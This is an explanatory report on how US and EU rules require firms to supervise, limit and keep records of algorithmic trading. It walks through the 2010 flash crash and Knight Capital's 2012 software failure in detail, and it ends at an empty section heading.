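# Record-keeping and human supervision rules for algorithmic trading

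## How trading software works and where people supervise it

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Banks and brokers use it to carry out large orders for clients. Other firms use it to trade with their own money, and the fastest of these are known as high-frequency traders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception. The guide defines algorithmic trading broadly, to include almost everything except programs that only point out an opportunity to a trader, who then does the rest by hand, and simple routers that only choose where to send an order.

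Trading software can send orders faster than any person can react, but the law requires people to supervise it. In the US, the main rule is the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers and dealers with access to markets. In the EU, it is Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on financial markets, together with RTS 6, a technical standard that sets out the details. Human supervision here means what a firm's own staff do to watch, limit and stop its trading software, as distinct from regulators' checks on the firm.

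### The path of one order

Suppose a pension fund asks a bank to sell one million shares at around €20 each. If the bank offered them all at once, the price would probably drop before most of them had sold. So a trader at the bank enters the whole amount as a parent order, which software will split into smaller child orders. The trader enters the share, the quantity and perhaps a minimum price, and chooses a strategy for splitting the order. One common strategy spreads the sales evenly over a period. Another sells more when the market's trading volume is higher. Up to this point the trader controls everything and can stop the order by not submitting it.

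Pressing it sends the order through the firm's pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on an order before it leaves the firm. For example, they compare its price with the current market price, and its size and value with set maximums. Some of these controls are soft blocks, warnings that the trader may override. ESMA recommends that overriding one should take some effort, such as retyping the details, presumably because people get used to clicking warnings away. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot get past it by changing the limit or splitting the order into pieces small enough to pass. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it by itself. Changing a hard limit requires a review involving the firm's risk management and compliance staff, so the person who wants to send the order cannot let it through alone.

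The algorithm then splits the order into smaller child orders. It might send 500 child orders of 2,000 shares over the afternoon, setting the time and price of each from live market data, and nobody approves them one by one. Each child order passes through its own pre-trade controls, but these would miss some serious errors. If the trader typed ten million shares instead of one million, every child order could still be for 2,000 shares, worth €40,000, and would look harmless. Citigroup's failure in 2022 began with a mistake in entering an order. Even if the trader types the right number, a faulty algorithm may keep selling after the million shares have gone, which is roughly what happened at Knight Capital in 2012. A limit on the parent order can catch the typing mistake, but catching the faulty algorithm takes a running total of the child orders. ESMA expects firms to have both, as well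 as limits on each child order.

The child order next reaches a trading venue, an exchange or similar market, whose computers match it with a buyer's order. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to set conditions for the pre-trade controls of the firms that trade on them. It also calls for both venues and firms to have the means to cancel unexecuted orders in an emergency. The firm can withdraw a child order while it waits for a buyer. Once the order has matched, the firm has sold the shares, and it can only buy them back at whatever price the market offers or hope that the venue cancels the trade as an obvious error. Kill functionality, informally called a kill switch, immediately cancels any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders but leaves completed trades in place.

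In real-time monitoring, staff watch live trading from the first child order to the last, with the help of automatic alerts. In the EU, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff independent of that trader must do this. Besides blocking a single order, they can take the steps ESMA lists: switching an algorithm off for one instrument, client or market, switching it off altogether, withdrawing from the market, and using the kill functionality.

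### Approving an order and watching it run

Pressing the button and watching the screen are different kinds of human supervision, and a person can do one well and the other badly.

The software waits while a trader decides whether to approve a parent order, so the trader can take ten seconds or ten minutes, however fast the software runs. Approval is weak because it covers only the instructions. The trader sees a quantity, a price limit and the name of a strategy, but the child orders do not exist yet, and their timing and prices will depend on later market conditions.

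A person who monitors live orders can see the software's real behaviour, including behaviour that nobody foresaw. But trading continues while the person thinks, and stopping it prevents only the trades that have not yet happened. Monitoring can catch a fault that appears halfway through an order, which prior approval cannot, but it is a poor defence against a mistyped order that executes in a second.

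EU law defines algorithmic trading as involving limited or no human intervention. ESMA expects some firms to argue that they fall outside this definition because a trader authorises every order before it is sent. It rejects this argument because a computer has still set some feature of the order. Approving each order therefore does not exempt a firm from the duty to monitor.

### Machine time and human time

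The effectiveness of monitoring depends on how much happens before a person can respond. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines over a year of data from a futures market run by CME, the Chicago exchange group. It reports that fast trading systems take between a few microseconds (millionths of a second) and a few tens of microseconds to handle each packet of market data. One live system in the study updated its picture of the market in about one microsecond.

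These speeds matter commercially because traders race each other. When news makes a standing price out of date, several firms try to trade against it while the firm that posted it tries to cancel it, and the first message to arrive wins. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found about one such race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies. The most common duration was 5 to 10 microseconds. The data were 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. More recent data, on four large US shares from December 2023 to December 2025, suggest that such races continue. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026)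 found that the gaps between market events in these data cluster around the time a message takes to reach the exchange and come back, which is what races would produce.

People are tens of thousands of times slower. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a large bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after correction for equipment delays, which is more than 20,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond race. Other large studies report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. The task was also simple, because the volunteers knew what was coming and had nothing to decide. When a person supervises an algorithm, EU rules allow up to five seconds for an alert to appear, and the person then has to notice what is wrong among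 many normal movements.

Some price movements end before a person can respond. In 2013 Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 "ultrafast extreme events", or mini flash crashes, in US share prices. In such an event, a price usually moves in one direction by at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, over ten or more trades. They suggested that at these time scales markets enter an all-machine phase, in which algorithms react to one another and people cannot intervene.

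Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, disputed the claim about algorithms reacting to one another. They found 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, a single order, which a human trader could have sent, moved the price by at least 0.5%. Because their data had timestamps only to the second, they had to extend the window to two seconds and space the trades evenly within each second, and they call for a repeat of the study with finer data. Both sets of findings are also historical, so they are limited evidence of how often such events happen now.

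Whether one big order or many algorithms move the price, human supervisors cannot step in halfway through, but the cause does affect which safeguard would help. A firm's own pre-trade control can stop one oversized order, but it cannot do much about many small, individually reasonable orders from different firms.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Reacting to a signal takes tenths of a second, but finding out what has gone wrong takes far longer. The best-known example is the flash crash one afternoon in 2010, which also did much to draw regulators' attention to automated trading. The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, reconstructed it in a joint report, whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

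US markets were already falling that day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm with a target of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", though it could have asked an intermediary to manage the sale or entered the orders by hand. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

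The volume target was a bad guide to how fast the algorithm should sell. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few lasting buyers had appeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. By CME Group's own account, the price then rose more than 40 points to 1097 in three minutes.

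Individual shares took longer to recover. At around 2:45, many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had passed preset thresholds, and people had to decide whether to restart them. They had to consider whether the prices were bad data, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and how much their firms already stood to lose. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some went back to trading by hand and could follow only part of their usual list because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Meanwhile, a few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., after people had time to check their data and systems.

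That suggests people need about 15 minutes to diagnose a problem. The figure is rough because it comes from a whole market on a very unusual day, and one firm with one faulty algorithm may be quicker or slower. Still, the diagnosis took minutes even for professionals with every reason to hurry.

The staffs concluded that automated execution of a large sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014) studied records that identify the account behind each futures trade. In *The Flash Crash*, they found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower participants just as buyers ran short. They write that public pressure led regulators and exchanges around the world to come up with measures against fast trading, ranging from transaction taxes to limits on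 how many messages a trader may send.

### Whether people could intervene, and whether they did

The mutual fund's sale raises two questions that are easily confused and that recur in every later failure. The first is whether a person could have intervened in time, given the limits, alerts, staff and powers in place. The second is whether anyone actually watched, understood and acted, and what evidence shows it.

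By 2:45 p.m., 13 minutes after it started, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising again. Thirteen minutes is long enough to notice a falling price and cancel an order, so someone had time to stop more than half of the sale. That person would also have needed an alert or a screen to watch, and the authority to cancel the order.

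A timeline of trades cannot show whether anybody was watching. An order that runs to its end looks the same in the market's records whether the trader was at lunch, was at the desk but missed the problem, or saw it and decided to carry on. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from inside the firm, such as alert logs, messages and the memories of the people involved. Whether anybody watched is also a separate question from whether anybody could intervene. A firm may have excellent alerts that nobody reads, or attentive staff who spot trouble at once but lack the power to stop anything.

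A mini flash crash happens too fast for anyone watching a screen to help, so it would be unfair to blame the monitoring staff. But someone chose the limit on order size beforehand, or neglected to set one. Most human supervision of trading at this speed has to take place in advance, through choices like that. Whether anyone understood and acted therefore depends on the people who set the limits, perhaps months before the order that tested them.

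## The US Market Access Rule

The Market Access Rule, formally SEC Rule 15c3-5, deals mostly with choices people make before trading starts. It covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to a US exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders much as an exchange does. Only member firms have this access to an exchange, so other investors must trade through one. The member is legally responsible for every order that arrives under its identifier, the code that identifies the member to the exchange.

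### Clients on a broker's connection

Before the rule, some brokers let clients use that identifier without checking their orders. Under an arrangement known as sponsored access, a hedge fund could send orders to the exchange without passing them through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access when nothing checked the orders on the way. The broker was liable for the trades but might not know about them, and some brokers took the client's word that it had its own controls.

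The extent of naked access is uncertain. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that explains the rule, cites a consultancy's estimate that it accounted for 38% of daily volume in US shares. Lime Brokerage, which commented on the proposal, gave a range of 10% to 38%, and even 10% would be a large amount of unchecked trading.

In September 2008, before the SEC adopted the rule, mistaken orders from a single market participant reportedly sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker trading through it went far over its credit limits. The SEC also calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if people took two minutes to notice. At the same rate,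 it would send 900,000 orders worth $5.4 billion in 15 minutes, about the time people needed to sort out the flash crash.

The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The release cites the crash as a striking example of how fast prices can move. But the rule would not have applied to the mutual fund's sale that day, because the fund sold futures on a share index. The rule covers securities, and ordinary futures contracts fall outside it, as the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirm. (These answers are the views of SEC staff and do not have the force of a rule.)

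Nearly all commenters supported the rule's goal, but some objected to its method. Small brokers used naked access to offer clients the speed that larger firms got from their own connections. The SEC acknowledged that checks would take away this advantage and might make some trading algorithms less effective, but judged that a safer market justified these losses. Other commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks, since every order ends up there. The SEC left exchanges free to add checks but kept the main duty on the broker. This makes practical as well as legal sense, because an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, while a broker can add up a client's orders across all the markets it connects to.

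Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011. The SEC gave firms until 30 November 2011 to set credit and capital limits and to comply with the rule for bonds, according to FindKnowDo's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The whole rule had been in force for eight months when Knight Capital failed.

### Automatic limits

Paragraph (b) requires a broker to establish, document and maintain a system of risk controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access. The requirement covers the firm's trading with its own money as well as its clients' trading. A broker's own software can malfunction just as a client's can, and the SEC kept this wide scope even though some commenters thought only naked access was dangerous enough to regulate.

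Paragraph (c) first requires the system to reject any order that would take a client over a preset credit limit or the broker over a preset capital limit. The broker must count orders toward these limits as it sends them, whether or not they have traded. Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades, either during the day or after the close. The SEC refused, because software can build up a large exposure before such a count catches up. For strategies in which only a small share of orders trade, however, the SEC lets a broker discount its open orders using a model of how many are likely to trade, as long as the broker keeps checking that the model is accurate.

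A broker may also divide a client's limit among markets. If the limit is $1 million and the client trades on five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 on each. The broker is then not allowed to raise the limit on one exchange by using the unused part of the limit on another.

The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds or they seem to be duplicates. The SEC gives the example of a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A broker can apply these bounds to each order or to all orders over a short period, which matters for sliced orders such as the pension fund's mistyped ten million shares. A credit limit, which protects the broker from losses it cannot afford, might not catch that mistake, because the whole order is worth about €200 million and a big pension fund could easily have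 a higher limit.

The remaining controls in paragraph (c) concern compliance with other rules. For example, they must stop orders during a trading halt, keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems, and ensure that "appropriate surveillance personnel" receive immediate reports of completed trades. The reporting requirement is the only part of the rule's text that gives a person live information, and it sets no deadline for reading the reports. The SEC expects checks for fraud and manipulation to be timely but does not require them to be immediate.

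### Who may change the limits

Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that clients do not police themselves. A broker may use software from an outside supplier, or from an exchange, if the supplier is independent of the client. But only the broker may decide to change a setting, and it has to find out for itself whether the software works rather than rely on the supplier's assurance.

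The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected that clients' technology can be as effective as anyone else's. That may well be true, but a client whose orders keep hitting a limit has a reason to loosen it. Clients can still add stricter limits of their own.

The rule makes one exception, for clients that are themselves brokers and know the final customer better. The two firms can agree in writing that the client will run certain compliance checks. For instance, the client could look for insider trading if the broker providing access sees only the combined trades of many customers. The broker providing access must always handle credit limits and checks for mistaken orders itself, and it remains responsible for the checks it hands over.

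Exclusive control matters most just after a limit has stopped an order. SEC staff accept that a broker may then raise the limit if the circumstances justify it and the firm follows its supervisory procedures and records its reasons. The person deciding has time to think, as when approving a parent order. But if the broker raises the limit habitually, it does little to restrict orders.

### The yearly review and the records

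Under paragraph (e), a broker must regularly review whether its controls work and promptly fix any problems. At least once a year, it must review all of its market access business, following written procedures, and document the review. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls and procedures comply with paragraphs (b) and (c) and that the review took place.

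Some firms told the SEC that the certification would be costly and would take supervisors away from other work. Others thought that a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm should sign it. The SEC insisted on the chief executive, partly hoping this would make the business and compliance sides of a firm talk to each other. But it let firms put the certification in the same document as the annual one that brokers already make about their general supervision.

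The SEC estimated that a firm's compliance staff would spend 60 hours on average on the reviews, the updates to procedures and the record-keeping. That is about a week and a half of one person's time, which is not much for a firm that trades in many markets. The chief executive's signature provides little assurance if the review is cursory.

The rule names the records that a broker must keep, and borrows the periods from the SEC's general record-keeping rule for brokers:

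| Record | Paragraph | How long the broker keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory procedures and a written description of the controls | (b) | Until three years after it stops using them |
| Written procedures for the yearly review | (e)(1) | Until three years after it stops using them |
| Documentation of each review | (e)(1) | At least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
| Chief executive's certification | (e)(2) | At least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place |

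The SEC also expects a broker to document how it chose each client's credit limit. All these records concern the design of the system and the yearly check on it. None of them would show which alerts appeared on a particular afternoon, who was at the desk or what they did, so a firm could keep them all perfectly and still be unable to prove that anyone was watching.

### What "reasonably designed" demands

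The rule gives no figures for any limit because the SEC did not want to impose one standard on brokers that face different risks, such as a broker for small investors and a broker for high-frequency traders. For example, ten identical orders within a second would be odd from a private investor but could be normal for a high-frequency trader, so a check for duplicate orders has to be looser for the trader.

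The rule requires credit and capital limits for particular sectors or securities "where appropriate". Deutsche Bank thought this wording was too vague and that a broker might break the rule without knowing it. The SEC replied that the wording gives firms flexibility. That is true, but it does not really answer the bank's objection, because a regulator usually looks at a limit after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to say that a lower one would have been appropriate.

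The 2014 staff answers are more helpful. A broker should be able to show why it chose a particular limit, how the limit meaningfully restricts its exposure, and how it checks that the limit still makes sense. On this reading, a mistaken order that gets through does not by itself prove a violation, because the duty is to design the controls reasonably. But a firm cannot defend a limit just because it exists if it is so high that no plausible error would reach it. A firm's best evidence is a note written when it set the limit, explaining what it knew about the client and why it chose that number, and a justification written after an accident is much less convincing.

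### Kill switches, staffing and response times

Rule 15c3-5 relies on automatic checks that reject bad orders before they reach the market. Its text does not require a kill switch, a minimum number of monitoring staff or a response time. SEC staff have ruled out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets an excessive order through and immediately sends a cancellation. The order might trade before the cancellation arrives. A kill switch has the same weakness, so a broker could not use one in place of the automatic checks.

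The staff allow a person to do the pre-trade checks only when the whole trade is manual, for example when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the checks must be automatic.

The broker's staff must be able to monitor the controls directly and adjust them in real time. The SEC also suggests, but does not require, an early warning when a client's trading comes close to a limit. These provisions mostly concern the staff's ability to intervene, and the rule is far less demanding about how often they actually do so. A firm with few people watching its screens could comply if its automatic limits were good enough.

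That is a sensible priority, since software can do serious damage in two minutes, but it leaves a gap. A faulty algorithm may send orders of normal size at normal prices and stay within a generous capital limit for a long time. Only a person who is watching the trading or reading alerts will then catch the fault, and the rule does not specify how many people should be watching or how soon they should react.

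FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers under the SEC, fills some of this gap with guidance. It asks firms with highly automated trading about controls such as kill switches. It also requires people at its member firms who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, a duty it announced in a 2016 notice. Registration links a named, qualified person to decisions that would otherwise be recorded only in the code, but it does not show whether anyone paid attention to the algorithm once it was running.

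### Overrides, wrong limits and missing reviews

Recent enforcement has dealt with ordinary failings. In 2026 TD Securities (USA) agreed to pay $85,000 to settle charges by the exchange Nasdaq Texas, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The charges covered a period from at least November 2021 to April 2026. For most of that time, the business belonged to Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024.

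Cowen had no system for documenting and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. It had also failed to apply one of its price checks to orders that clients amended electronically. The fines for this and a similar matter totaled $225,000.

Without a record of why traders overrode warnings, neither the firm nor the exchange can tell whether a trader checked the order or dismissed the warning without checking. Traders may have made good decisions throughout those four years, but there would be little evidence of it.

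The SEC charged Liquidnet, which runs alternative trading systems, with failing to set correct credit caps and failing to restrict access to customers' confidential trading information, according to Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations*. Even vigilant staff may not make up for a wrong cap, because an alert tied to it will go off too late or not at all.

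Both cases were based on missing or faulty safeguards. These defects are much easier to prove than inattention because they show up in the firm's files.

FINRA finds similar faults in its routine examinations and collects them in an annual oversight report, most recently in December 2025 (FINRA, 2025). FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance describes firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business, or who had no documents to justify them. Some changed credit limits during the day without approval, or raised them temporarily without a reliable way to lower them again. Some let an exchange choose the limits for them, which breaches the requirement of exclusive control. Others exempted whole types of order from their price checks.

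Firms also failed to document the yearly review. In some cases they had no list of the systems, controls and limits they had reviewed. This undermines the chief executive's certification, because nobody can later tell what it was based on. FINRA does not give the number of firms with each fault, so its findings do not show how common each one is.

The guidance also describes good practice, and its advice on soft blocks comes closest in the US material to testing whether people think before releasing an order. Written procedures should list the steps for handling an order that triggers a warning. The person who releases the order should record what they found and why they released it, and a supervisor should separately check whether those reasons were sound. The firm should then use the results when it assesses how well its controls work. Staff could end up pasting in the same phrase every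 time, but a supervisor who reads the entries would at least notice.

When an algorithm slices an order and sells fast enough to drive the price down, each child order looks reasonable compared with the latest price, because the algorithm itself has moved that price. FINRA suggests using the price at the time of the first child order as the benchmark, so that the firm can see how far all the orders together have pushed the market. It also recommends testing whether hard blocks stop orders when they should. Both are examples of good practice, and neither appears in the text of the rule.

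### Changes proposed in 2026

The main provisions of the rule have changed little since 2010, but a larger reform would change a small part of it. Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026) explains that the SEC proposed on 11 June 2026 to abolish Rule 611. Rule 611 generally keeps a trading venue from executing an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the proposal includes matching amendments to the Market Access Rule.

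These amendments presumably concern an exemption in paragraph (b). To comply with Rule 611, exchanges use brokers to forward orders to other markets with better prices. The orders have already passed one broker's checks, so the forwarding broker only has to screen them for mistakes. The exemption cites Rule 611 by number and would have to be rewritten if that rule were repealed. The limits, the requirement of exclusive control and the chief executive's certification do not depend on Rule 611.

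In October, Lyudvig reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) that the changes could come in early 2027. In November, the SEC separately proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US database for tracking orders (Traders Magazine, *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026).

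## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the Market Access Rule. In 2011 and 2012 Knight's trading, for itself and for customers, accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

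The most detailed public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which covers Knight's code, e-mails, monitoring tools and internal reviews. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

Until then, outsiders had to guess at the cause. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, favoured the theory of Nanex, a market data firm that had studied the trades millisecond by millisecond. Nanex found a program repeatedly buying at the higher quoted price and immediately selling at the lower one, and inferred that Knight had released its testing software onto the live market. Others thought that Knight had made a $5 billion purchase in 20 minutes instead of five weeks. Bloomberg blamed a dormant system that somebody had activated by accident, according to Slashdot's *Knight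 Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software*, and this was closer to the actual cause. Nanex had excellent data on the trades, but the records that explained them were in Knight's own files.

### A retired function and a missed server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into child orders for trading venues. It had once included a function named Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded by Power Peg's child orders, and the function stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

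Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other parts of the software could still call it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after a parent order was complete if it ran. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because nobody expected it to run again, and the defect did no harm for seven years.

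The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a new programme for orders from small investors on 1 August 2012. The SEC approved it on 3 July, four weeks before the launch, although Knight may have begun preparing earlier. Knight wrote new code for the router to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker that could be set to "yes" on an order. Setting the flag to "yes" started Power Peg in the old code, but in the new code it sent the order to the functions for the NYSE programme. Reusing the flag was therefore safe only if no working server still had the old code.

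The router ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, which is normally cautious, but a technician missed one. The router's team had no written procedures for installing code, though other groups at Knight did, and nobody had to check the technician's work. So nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg on it.

The accident required all of these decisions. If Knight had picked a new flag, the eighth server would probably have mishandled or rejected some orders without flooding the market. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have filled each order once and stopped.

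### The trading and the loss

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

The router turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each parent order. The trades totalled 397 million shares in 154 companies. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so catching the fault required a running total rather than a limit on each child order. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

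Knight had a price control that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the router received the order. It did not apply to the 212 parent orders, because they had arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would not have stopped repeated orders at prices within that range.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Its trading also moved prices against it. In 37 companies, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors trading at the time got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

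The NYSE cancelled trades in only six companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight had to get rid of the rest. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares Knight had accumulated, at a discount. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, well above its $289 million revenue for the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012).

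A group of investors hastily put in $400 million, which saved the firm from bankruptcy. Customers were slower to come back, and trading on Knight Match, a Knight system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% from July to August, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm, in July 2013.

MoneyWeek's *The reign of the machines* cites the Princeton economist Burton Malkiel, who thought the episode proved how resilient modern markets are, because other traders readily took the other side of Knight's orders and prices soon returned to normal. That seems fair for the market as a whole, but those traders' profits came largely from Knight's losses.

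### The warnings and who saw them

The first warnings were automatic e-mails, which an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. as the router processed NYSE programme orders for trading before the open. The e-mails mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, when the market opened, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault. The messages named Power Peg, the function that was about to fail, so a reader who knew the router's history could have gone straight to the right code. But Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, and an e-mail saying it was disabled would not have seemed urgent.

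Once trading began, the unwanted positions appeared in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, counting purchases and short sales together. But no automatic control enforced the limit, so the router kept sending orders after the account exceeded it.

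Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the account at the open. Knight monitored risk mainly with PMON, a system that showed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON had no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to remember them. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when volume was high, and volume was very high that morning. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new positions had come from.

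Nanex, an outside company using public data, had automatic alerts that Knight's own risk monitor lacked. According to Martens (2012), these alerts went off on hundreds of stocks as soon as the market opened, and several stocks were trading more than 100 times a second.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) reported in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* that some Knight employees and NYSE officials spotted the erratic orders in the first minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. The employees spoke anonymously, but the NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said publicly that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open.

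People at Knight were watching, and some knew early on that something was wrong. The SEC did not specify who received each message, which figures senior staff saw or what they decided to do next. This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from confusion about the cause and how much from reluctance to stop trading.

### The attempted repair

Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flag on incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the router sent even more orders.

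Going back to the previous version was a natural thing to try, though it looks absurd in hindsight. The trouble had begun on the first morning of a new release, and engineers often respond to a bad release by reverting it. The staff suspected the new code and did not know that the old version contained the real fault. The attempt was so costly because Knight was still trading while they tested the idea.

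Several accounts describe Knight as having no off switch. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were bewildered, because executives typically have a simple command to halt trading. The Daily Beast wrote only that if there was an off switch, nobody pushed it. The SEC criticized Knight for having no procedures to halt the router when it malfunctioned, and for not telling its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

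A written rule would have mattered even if the staff had a switch to disconnect the router. Disconnecting it would also have stopped genuine customer orders, and SMARS alone handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares. Without a rule, somebody had to decide on the spot whether the problem was serious enough to justify that. The decision would presumably have been easier if Knight had agreed beforehand, for example, to disconnect the router whenever an unexplained position exceeded a certain size, and to investigate afterwards.

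One of Knight's trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the firm had no similar stop for the router or for its total exposure.

### How much time people had

Knight's final positions, long and short together, came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 2,700 seconds. The following table uses that average to estimate roughly how much a faster response could have saved. It assumes that the positions grew steadily, which they did not.

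| Moment | Time from the start | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| The 33 Account passes its $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million |
| An alert appears | 5 seconds | $12 million |
| A person decides to stop, 30 seconds after the alert | 35 seconds | $86 million |
| People finish a diagnosis as slow as the one after the flash crash | 15 minutes | $2.2 billion |
| Trading actually stops | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

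The five seconds for the alert is the maximum under current EU rules, which did not apply to Knight. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and it gives a person little time to decide whether to cut off a firm's customers.

Only a hard block could have enforced the $2 million limit, because the account would have passed it before a person could react. But a person who stopped the trading after 35 seconds would have prevented almost 99% of the final position. Knight lost about seven cents for each dollar of its final position, so at the same ratio the resulting $86 million position would have lost around $6 million. The loss might well have been smaller, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price.

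The real rate varied a lot. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that NYSE volume that morning was 12% above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was about six times the average, and had nearly disappeared by 10:15. These figures cover all trading, not just Knight's, but they suggest that the positions grew slowly at first and much faster later. Even if the positions had grown at a tenth of their average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds.

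If the losses began slowly, early intervention would have been even more valuable. Senior staff noticed the positions at the open and the exchange called within minutes, so a person had time to prevent most of the loss. The firm also had 89 minutes before the open to prevent the loss entirely.

### Records, reviews and the certificate

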